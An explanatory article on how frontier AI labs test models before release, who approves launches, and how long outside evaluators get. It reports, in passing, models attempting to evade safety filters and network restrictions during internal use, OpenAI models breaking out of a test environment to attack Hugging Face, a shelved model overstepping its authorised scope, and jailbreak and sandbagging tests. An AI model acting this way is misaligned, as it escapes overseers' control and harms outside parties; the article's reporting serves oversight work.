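# Pre-release safety testing at frontier AI labs: how long it takes, how it is decided, and how claims that it was rushed are judged

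## What happens between training a model and releasing it?

Pre-release safety testing is the work an AI developer does to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves in harmful ways before offering it to outside users. The term mostly refers to testing of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A small number of companies ("labs"), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models. Since 2024, employees, outside testers, journalists and plaintiffs have accused labs of cutting some of this testing short or bypassing it. People on both sides often cite a number of days, weeks or months, which is hard to interpret without knowing what a lab does between the end of training and release.

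Outsiders know the stages between training and release mainly from documents the labs publish about their own work. The stages overlap and labs return to earlier ones, but the order is much the same at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### From the training run to the launch

Engineers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of text and other data, from which it learns to predict what comes next. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, the engineers turn it into a product by training it further on example answers, ratings of its answers and tasks with checkable results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, describes the aim of this stage as an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document called Claude's constitution. Most of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests also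 comes from post-training, so late changes at this stage can alter the behaviour that safety testers are measuring.

During training, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints or snapshots, and testing starts on these. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots, then bases its final judgement on the release candidate (the version it means to ship) and the trend in the earlier results. It also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because when a model refuses to discuss pathogens, testers learn little about what it could tell a determined user. When Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests), it sampled 1,000 test transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot and a further version, according to the company's system card, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

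Testers first put these checkpoints through capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Lab staff assemble sets of tasks, run the model on them automatically and score the results. For the most serious subjects, specialists work with the model by hand. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out, so part of the work is elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability through better prompting, tools or extra training.

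OpenAI's assessment of the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, shows how pre-release testing can proceed. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company first ran the model on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training, a problem known as contamination, so staff built a second set of tasks from 20 severe and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attack chains against both. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity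 in its safety framework, the published rules on which safeguards a model's capabilities require before development or release can continue.

Not every model gets the full set of tests. For models that do not advance the frontier, Anthropic may skip uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people do a dangerous task, reasoning that the results would probably not change its risk assessment.

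Safeguards are the measures that limit harm from a capable model, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and restricted access, and labs test them separately from capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, puts the capability assessments before the safeguards. Much of safeguard testing is red-teaming, in which staff, paid crowd workers, outside firms and other AI models try to make a model behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. Engineers then train the model or adjust its filters to resist the attacks that succeeded.

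OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one safeguard test in which attacker models wrote prompts designed to jailbreak earlier GPT models, meaning to trick them into giving unsafe help with biology, violence or cyberattacks. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had written none of the training data, so Astra could not do well on them just because it had trained against the same attacker. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the cyber jailbreaks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that gap may come from the test's design, since prompts written to defeat older models tend to make those models look worse. The card's jailbreak tests also left out the filters that surround the model in production, so they measured only one of several layers of protection.

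A lab's own employees usually use a model before the public does. This internal deployment (a lab's use of a model for its own work, before or without public release) is both a risk and a source of evidence. For Astra, OpenAI introduced "blocking" evaluations of alignment (roughly, whether a model stays within what its developers and users intend) before any internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before staff could use the model widely as a coding agent. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, it found attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, attempts to access a service illegitimately. Behaviour that rare is hard to catch with a test set of a few hundred tasks.

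Evaluators from outside the lab start testing the model around the same time. Two of the best known are METR, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They report their findings to the lab, which may publish parts of the report. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company ran most of the evaluations itself, and outside findings contribute to its launch decision. OpenAI's card for Astra includes alignment evaluations by the UK institute and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models. What external evaluators can learn depends on what the lab gives them, which *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides into access to the model, information about it, and time. Often they can only send prompts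 and read the answers, and they have sometimes had less than a week. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

Testers and managers then give the results to the people authorised by the lab's framework or internal rules to approve a launch, who can approve it, attach conditions or hold it back. Some labs and researchers want the evidence presented as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Decision-makers can also send the model back a few stages. OpenAI, for example, delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections.

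When a lab launches a model, it also publishes a system card, a report on how it tested the model and what it found. Anthropic publishes one with each model and gives its overall view of the danger from all its models in a separate Risk Report, which follows a different schedule. Labs can also update a card after launch. OpenAI amended the Astra card on three dates in its first month, and one amendment corrected health scores that had come from a misconfigured test.

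Labs often release a model in stages and correct problems as use reveals them, a practice known as iterative deployment. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities first, and more defenders of computer systems access later. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 went at first only to "trusted partners", at the request of the US government, which wanted time for capability assessments, and that it reached the public on 9 July 2026. A lab may also release one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, but Anthropic offers Fable to everyone and Mythos, which has looser safeguards, only to vetted users. A model's "release" can therefore refer to several dates.

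### What "tested for N weeks" can mean

The length of testing most often means calendar time. The useful measure is the testing window, the time between testers' first access to a near-final model and its release. Even that includes nights, weekends, time lost to broken test software and days spent waiting for a new checkpoint. It may also include repair work. OpenAI delayed Astra by weeks and spent them partly on building protections and partly on testing them, so the length of the delay doesn't show how much time went to each.

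A person may instead mean the amount of work done inside the window. Ten specialists with a model for one week put in more hours than one specialist with it for a month. Charnock and colleagues assume constant staffing when they compare short and long evaluations, so more days mean more expert hours. That assumption is reasonable for their purpose, but it may not hold in a dispute about a real launch, where the lab could have doubled the team because the date was close. Automation further weakens the link between days and work done, since a program can run thousands of attacks overnight.

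The version a lab releases may differ from the version it tested. When testing finds a fault, the lab changes the model, and nobody has tested the changed model in quite that form. OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of its two GPT-6.2 models after it saw regressions in their resistance to jailbreaks, according to the company's card as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Labs address the problem partly through regression testing, in which they run old attacks again on the new version. The problem is greater for external evaluators. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change so much during a window of 20 business days that the outside results no longer describe what the public gets. A longer window, which they favour on other grounds, can therefore widen the gap between the tested and released versions unless the lab supplies updated checkpoints.

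A model version includes its safeguards as well as its weights. Gray Swan, a firm that specialises in automated attacks, ran 1,810 of them on a checkpoint of Astra with safeguards enabled, while OpenAI ran several of its own alignment tests with the system-level safeguards off. Both approaches are legitimate, since testing without safeguards shows how the underlying model behaves and testing with them gives some indication of what customers will encounter.

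A hypothetical launch shows how widely measures of testing time can differ for the same model. A lab releases a model on 2 July. Automated tests began on 2 January, on the first of five early checkpoints, and each round took two engineers one working day. On 2 June the lab gave a near-final checkpoint to an external evaluator and to a red team of ten, who tested it for 15 working days. The red team found problems, the engineers retrained the model, and the final version was ready on 26 June. The same ten people tested that version every day from 26 June to 1 July.

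| Claim about the invented launch | What it counts |
|---|---|
| "Six months of testing" | 2 January to 2 July, from the first test of any checkpoint |
| "A 30-day testing window" | 2 June to 2 July, from first access to a near-final model |
| "1,760 hours of testing" | 80 hours on early checkpoints, 1,200 on the near-final one, 480 on the final one (eight-hour days) |
| "Six days of testing" | 26 June to 1 July, on the version released |

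Every line of the table is true, so a company spokesman will cite the top line, a disgruntled tester will cite the bottom one, and both will be accurate. The external evaluator could add that it never saw the released model. How much this matters depends on what the retraining changed. If it altered only the tone of the answers, most of the June results still apply. If it altered how the model uses tools or when it refuses, the safety assessment depends much more on the testing done in the last six days.

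### Too short, too weak, or bypassed

An accusation that a launch was rushed can contain three different complaints, and they call for different evidence.

Testing is too short when the method is sound but the testers lack the time to finish it, repeat it or go deeper. Charnock and colleagues judge that outside evaluators given three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed, and often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They base this judgement on published evaluation reports, the research literature and discussions with experts, not on a comparison of what the same team finds in one week and in six.

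Testing can also fall short because the method is weak, and repeating the same test for longer does not fix that. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an online influence campaign, and the score fell in the range that the company's rules associate with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test measured persuasion of simulated people instead of real ones and appeared saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the top to distinguish between models. In November 2026 the company made a broader criticism of test methods, saying that tests that use a single prompt and count refusals may miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

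A lab bypasses a procedure when it skips a step that its own rules or the law require, overrides the result, or launches the model before the result is in. The length of testing doesn't settle whether this happened, since a lab can follow every rule in four days or release a model without a required sign-off after half a year. Skipping a test is not a bypass if the rules allow it. For example, Anthropic's process openly allows it to skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, though a critic may still think the exemption unwise.

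A former employee of the invented lab might say that it "gave safety six days". If the lab's framework required ten working days of testing on the final version, the launch broke that rule, and the framework and the calendar are enough to prove it. If the framework set no minimum, someone has to show what the testers left undone to support the claim that six days were too few. If the red team had only single-prompt tests to run, the model may have been poorly tested because the tests were too limited, rather than because the testers had too little time.

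## Who inside a lab decides that a model is ready?

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision to release a model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a safety officer decide together. Each company sets out these roles in its safety framework, along with the evidence staff must write up and the board's powers. Neither framework sets a minimum number of days for testing.

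### OpenAI: a safety group advises and the chief executive decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical." A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

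Before a launch, OpenAI staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, at its most capable settings. Each test has a score, chosen in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as red-teaming by experts or a laboratory study by an outside body.

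If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. The group then recommends the launch, asks for more tests of the safeguards, or proposes different conditions. Its recommendation goes to the chief executive or the designated person, who can reject it.

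The slowest parts of this procedure are optional. If the automated scores stay below their thresholds, the group may recommend no further action, and a deep dive happens only if the group wants one. OpenAI says it relies on automated tests to keep up with more frequent releases. A model with low scores could complete the procedure in days without anyone breaking a rule. Whether that would be reasonable depends on how well the automated tests track the real danger, and OpenAI relies on periodic deep dives to check that.

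The Safety Advisory Group has no veto. OpenAI states that its leadership can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster" a launch. Leadership also appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. Only the board can overrule the chief executive. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions, but a launch does not need the board's approval beforehand. A chief executive's decision to launch a model against the group's advice would therefore comply with the framework, unlike the alleged bypassing of another OpenAI body, the Deployment Safety Board. The framework's "fast track" speeds up the group's response to a newly discovered risk but does not provide a quicker route to a launch.

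OpenAI's 2025 framework did not specify safeguards for models with Critical cyber abilities. The company undertook to halt development of any such model until it had specified adequate ones, and it expected to update the framework before a model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out such abilities in GPT-6 Astra. Eleven days later it said that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September it formally placed Astra at the Critical level and described the safeguards that this required. Because OpenAI was still revising its rules for Critical models when it already had one, it is harder for outsiders to tell whether the company applied a standard to Astra or adapted the standard to suit it.

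Since then OpenAI has added more required reviews. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before outside customers get it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI also argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration for now. The November post is looser than the framework about the Safety Advisory Group's role. OpenAI writes in the post that the group "may" review its determinations, while under the framework the group reviews every launch in scope.

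AI Lab Watch's outside critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the 2025 document clearly better than its predecessor but underspecified. Its main complaint about the safeguards was that OpenAI does not say how confident it must be that they work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The complaint is fair, because OpenAI's test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the people who apply that test also decide what counts as sufficient.

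### Anthropic: two people decide and the board usually hears afterwards

At Anthropic, the central document is the Risk Report. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the company publishes one every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly released models and any models used internally that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Staff set out the test results, the safeguards, the remaining risk from each threat, and whether they think the benefits justify that risk. In-house experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.

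The report and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and decide on any development or release that follows from it. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who can choose some of the company's directors.

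On a plain reading, the officer can block a launch, because the officer's duties include approving relevant release decisions. On paper, nobody at OpenAI below the board has that power. But Anthropic does not explain what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, or who can remove the officer. The veto would be weak if the chief executive could replace the officer at will. The board and the trust have to approve a Risk Report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

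Anthropic issues Risk Reports on a schedule separate from its model launches, so a model can launch between two reports. The company's policy requires it to publish a risk analysis at release only if the new model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. OpenAI modelled its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports on documents that Anthropic introduced in 2024, but Anthropic's current policy doesn't require staff to complete an equivalent for every launch. Outsiders who want to know what information the decision-makers had at the time may have only the system card to consult.

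Outside review can also come too late to affect the decision. Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. The trust can request a review in other cases. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, but the chief executive and the officer have already made their decision by then. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier and may later require this. Roughly once a year, it also commissions a third party to review whether it followed its main procedures. That review could help settle a claim that the company skipped a step, but not a claim that the step was too weak.

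Anthropic's earlier policy set a timetable for testing, which the company concluded had caused rushing. The first version called for evaluations every three months. In a review of its first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished its latest round three days late and that the extra days had allowed better elicitation. Some of its evaluations had also lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". The current policy sets no interval for testing a model.

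A rule about how often to test is a poor substitute for a rule about how long to test. If testers must start again every three months, the next deadline limits how long they can spend on the current round. A minimum testing period would guarantee them time, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has promised one.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) put more weight on a safety case, a written argument that safeguards had reduced a model's risk to an acceptable level. Staff had to make this case when a model reached a "critical capability level", such as the ability to give significant help with serious cyberattacks. The company would make the model generally available only after a corporate governance body had found the case adequate. In the first version, from May 2024, the company also aimed to test its models at every sixfold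 increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with gains in efficiency) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, a leadership team decided whether a model was ready after an internal review. Meta promised not to release any model it rated "high" risk and to stop developing any it rated "critical". xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 relied more on benchmark scores. For instance, xAI aimed for a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. Such a target gives outsiders something to check, but a lab can meet it more easily by wording the test requests in ways that already make the model refuse.

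### When a competitor moves first

OpenAI and Anthropic both have clauses that tie their own precautions to those of other companies. They argue that holding back a dangerous model does little good if a rival releases an equally dangerous one the next week. Standards could fall everywhere if each lab points to another to justify weakening its precautions, and the two companies deal with this risk differently.

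| Situation | OpenAI's framework (2025) | Anthropic's policy (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A rival releases a model at a dangerous level without comparable safeguards | May lower its own requirements, if this adds no meaningful risk overall, it announces the change, and it stays more protective than the rival | No promise to delay; the board and trust must approve if comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision |
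| All rivals with similarly advanced models can make a strong case for safety | Usual requirements | Will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can |
| The lab is clearly ahead | Usual requirements | Will require a strong case for safety, and delay for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |

OpenAI starts with a fixed requirement that it may relax. Before doing so, it must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, which could be hard from outside. It must also announce any change, which gives critics a chance to object. Anthropic's two promises to delay, by contrast, apply only under certain competitive conditions, and only to models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. Broadly, a model crosses that threshold if it could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has helped to double the pace of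 progress. If several labs were close together and one had weak safeguards, neither promise would apply. Anthropic considers a situation like this likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, made a stronger commitment than its current one. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A missing safeguard did not always require a pause, however. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to use interim measures when it could not introduce the required safeguards at once, if those measures reduced the risk to an acceptable level. That level did not depend on what other companies were doing.

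Version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite, ended that pledge. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it declines to commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones lose the ability to do useful safety research. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. A lab always has that freedom, so this does not restore the pledge.

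People close to the policy disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise its commitments and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic employees had told him, in almost every conversation on the subject, that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. Both accounts can be true, because the written policy allowed the company to change its commitments even though some of the staff who promoted it spoke as if it didn't.

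Both companies have nonetheless slowed down this year without a competitor clause requiring them to. In September OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time while staff worked on safety and security. On 30 November it cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common industry standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and says it decided this independently of any security incidents, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Both companies gave up development time, which is evidence against the view that competitive pressure always prevails. But the decisions were left to executives, who could have chosen not to slow down.

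### How an outside study graded the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues from the non-profit SaferAI set out to measure how much these frameworks commit a company to do. They graded the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they gave their reasons, quotations from the framework and a suggestion for improvement.

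Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best practice of any company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: which safeguards the company will use | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: how the company looks for risks | 16% | 47% |
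| Analysis and evaluation: how much risk is acceptable and which measurements trigger action | 17% | 39% |

Governance had the widest gap, and labs have the least excuse for that one, since naming a risk officer or an auditor requires no scientific advance. Stelling and colleagues found a detailed description of an executive risk officer only at Anthropic, which scored 75% on that criterion. G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned a similar role but gave no details. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. In testing and evaluation, even the best practices combined amounted to little, perhaps because the methods are immature.

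The frameworks' wording also makes it hard to prove that a company broke a promise. Many companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and they often don't make clear who has the final say. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Vague commitments matter more as lawmakers begin to attach legal duties to the frameworks. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document that relates its practices to the new laws, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

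The researchers graded what companies had written down, so a lab could score badly despite good habits, or well despite bad ones. They acknowledge this, and that the scoring involved judgement. The standard they used came from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study, and a lab could reasonably object that AI is too young a field to be compared with nuclear power. The study also predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so the 34% applies to an earlier version, which had a firmer pledge to pause than the current one.

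### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, but OpenAI disputed that the team was gone. The team had assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the report, senior staff in existing teams took over responsibility, with separate people in charge of biological risk and cybersecurity, and OpenAI described the change as streamlining. The reported change came weeks after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

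*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin added the denial to the article on 18 August and acknowledged that the publication should have asked OpenAI for comment beforehand. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by then.

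Other coverage, such as Dent (2026), *OpenAI Reportedly Disbanded Its Preparedness Team As Part Of A 'Streamlining' Process*, relayed the same claim without adding independent evidence. The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest, since both describe separate leaders for separate risks. OpenAI calls this a team under one head, while the newspaper calls it the end of the team. The practical question is whether anyone still considers the risks in combination, for example when a model's skill at hacking would also help it escape the controls on its other abilities. Constantin wrote that no single team now had a complete view of the risks. By OpenAI's account Jain would have one, and under the framework the Safety Advisory Group should too.

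The reorganisation broke no rule in the Preparedness Framework, whichever account is right. In that document, OpenAI gave the formal powers to the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive and the board, and did not require a dedicated team to write the reports. Outsiders would need to know whether the number of people doing the work rose or fell and whether they stayed independent of the product teams, but neither account covers this.

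### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release that did not go ahead

In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed the Wall Street Journal's account that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, meaning roughly that it did things its users had not permitted. In its November post, OpenAI confirmed that it had held the model back and gave this as an example of what it does when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

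The framework covers this kind of failure fairly well. For a model with High or Critical abilities, staff must write two Safeguards Reports, one on the risk from malicious users and one on the risk that the model itself causes severe harm. One way to argue that such a model is safe is to show that it consistently follows instructions and that those instructions rule out the dangerous actions. That would be hard to show for a model that oversteps its permissions. In principle, the Safety Advisory Group would then have found the safeguards insufficient, and the chief executive or a designated person would have accepted its advice.

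Nobody has publicly confirmed this. OpenAI has not named the person who made the decision or said what the Safety Advisory Group recommended. It has not published the tests, how often the model overstepped, or what result would have been good enough. The decision may have come through the formal procedure, or executives may simply not have wanted to release an unreliable agent two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

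The case is still good evidence that internal test results can stop a planned launch at OpenAI, but it is weaker evidence that they would do so when the company had more to lose. GPT-6 Astra was already on the market, so customers still had a flagship model. OpenAI dated its system card for GPT-6.2 only seven weeks after the news of the shelving, so the wait was short whether GPT-6.2 is a repaired version of the shelved model or a separate one. One stopped release also does not show how many others should have been stopped. To estimate that, an outsider would need the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations for the models that did launch, which OpenAI does not routinely publish.

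## How long are frontier models tested before release?

In published cases since late 2024, outside evaluators have had between three days and three weeks to test a new frontier model before its release. Labs rarely publish how long their own staff tested a model. Outsiders have to piece testing times together from system cards, evaluators' reports and company posts.

### The published figures

People who think testing has become too fast usually compare it with the roughly six months between the end of GPT-4's training and its launch in March 2023. OpenAI used that time to make the model safer as well as to test it, so not all of it was testing. The company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 but did not say how long any of them had access to the model.

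*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, collects later figures from system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so the list is best used to find the original documents. It includes only models for which at least an approximate testing time has been published.

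The table below follows that list and adds Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-6 Astra, and two models from 2025 whose safety reports came late. The evaluators are METR, Apollo Research, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), its American counterpart CAISI, and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. "Not disclosed" means that none of these sources gives the information.

| Model | Release | Internal testing | Outside access | Version outsiders tested | Source |
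|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | About six months, including repairs | Not disclosed | Early versions | OpenAI's card, via miclchen |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | February 2024 | Not disclosed | "A number of weeks" | A February 2024 checkpoint | Google's report, via miclchen |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | Not disclosed; disputed | About two and a half months (inferred) | Several snapshots | OpenAI's card, via miclchen |
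| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | Not disclosed | 6 days (METR) | Not disclosed | METR, via miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | Not disclosed | About a week (METR) | Not disclosed | METR, via miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | Not disclosed | 7 days (METR) | An earlier checkpoint | OpenAI's card, via miclchen |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |
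| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | April 2025 | Not disclosed; disputed | 15 days or three weeks | Not disclosed | OpenAI's card and METR, via miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | Not disclosed | One week | Not disclosed | Charnock and colleagues |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Not disclosed | Three weeks (METR) | Pre-release checkpoints | METR, via miclchen |
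| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | September 2025 | Not disclosed | A week or less (AISI, Apollo) | An early snapshot | Anthropic's card, via miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | November 2025 | Not disclosed | Two weeks (METR) | Pre-release checkpoints | METR, via miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | Not disclosed | 8 days (AISI); one week (CAISI) | Not disclosed | Anthropic's card, via miclchen |
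| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | Not disclosed | 3 working days (AISI); one week (CAISI) | Two checkpoints (Apollo) | Anthropic's card, via miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | Not disclosed | 8 days (SecureBio) | Two pre-release checkpoints | OpenAI's card, via miclchen |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | At least four weeks, including repairs | 3 days (Apollo) | A near-final version | OpenAI |

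None of the 17 models in the table has a figure for internal testing alone. Fifteen have no entry, and the entries for GPT-4 and Astra combine testing with repair work. Outside access is blank for three models, and the version is blank for seven.

Fourteen of the 17 rows belong to OpenAI and Anthropic. Miclchen's list has no entry for Meta or xAI, and its only Google entry is a vague "number of weeks" for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The comparison is unfair because a lab that admits to a three-day testing window looks worse than one that publishes nothing.

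Published testing times need to be compared with care because the same evaluation can be counted differently. The evaluation of o3 and o4-mini is listed as 15 days in OpenAI's system card and three weeks in METR's report. For GPT-5, METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. The evaluation therefore took three weeks of the four between first access and release. That four-week window is the only recent one in the table that reaches the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice, but miclchen could not establish whether METR kept its access until the release.

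CAISI tested Claude Opus 4.5 for a week, including "at least 2–3 days" of red-teaming, so its testers may have spent less than half of that time attacking the model. AISI tested Opus 4.5 for eight days, starting on 13 November. Anthropic launched the model on 24 November, which left only a few days to act on anything AISI found near the end of its testing.

### What evaluators have said about their time and access

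METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023. It then seemed to have no special access for a time, according to the AI Lab Watch blog post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. The post argued that people in AI safety wrongly assumed METR had a standing arrangement with the labs. By late summer 2024, METR was testing OpenAI's models again. It got access to o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview on 3 September, and finished testing both on 9 September, three days before the launch.

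METR has usually treated these windows as a limit on what it could conclude. In its report on o3 and o4-mini, it described working "over only three weeks", although that is one of the longest periods in the table. It did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that some recent evaluators have had more time and could read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. They still describe access as inconsistent and measured in "days rather than weeks".

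A lab can make a short testing period more useful by sharing what it already knows. In one evaluation, OpenAI formally confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This gave METR a rough check against a much larger set of tests that it had no time to repeat, though it had to rely on OpenAI's statement.

Evaluators of Anthropic's models have had some of the shortest testing periods. Charnock and colleagues report one week for both Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but give less than a week for Sonnet 4.5 in a footnote about Apollo and AISI. Anthropic gave AISI an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025 and launched the model on 29 September. The two figures differ because a week passed between access and release, but the evaluators had to finish before launch. miclchen quotes Anthropic acknowledging "fairly short notice" and a "very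 rapid turnaround".

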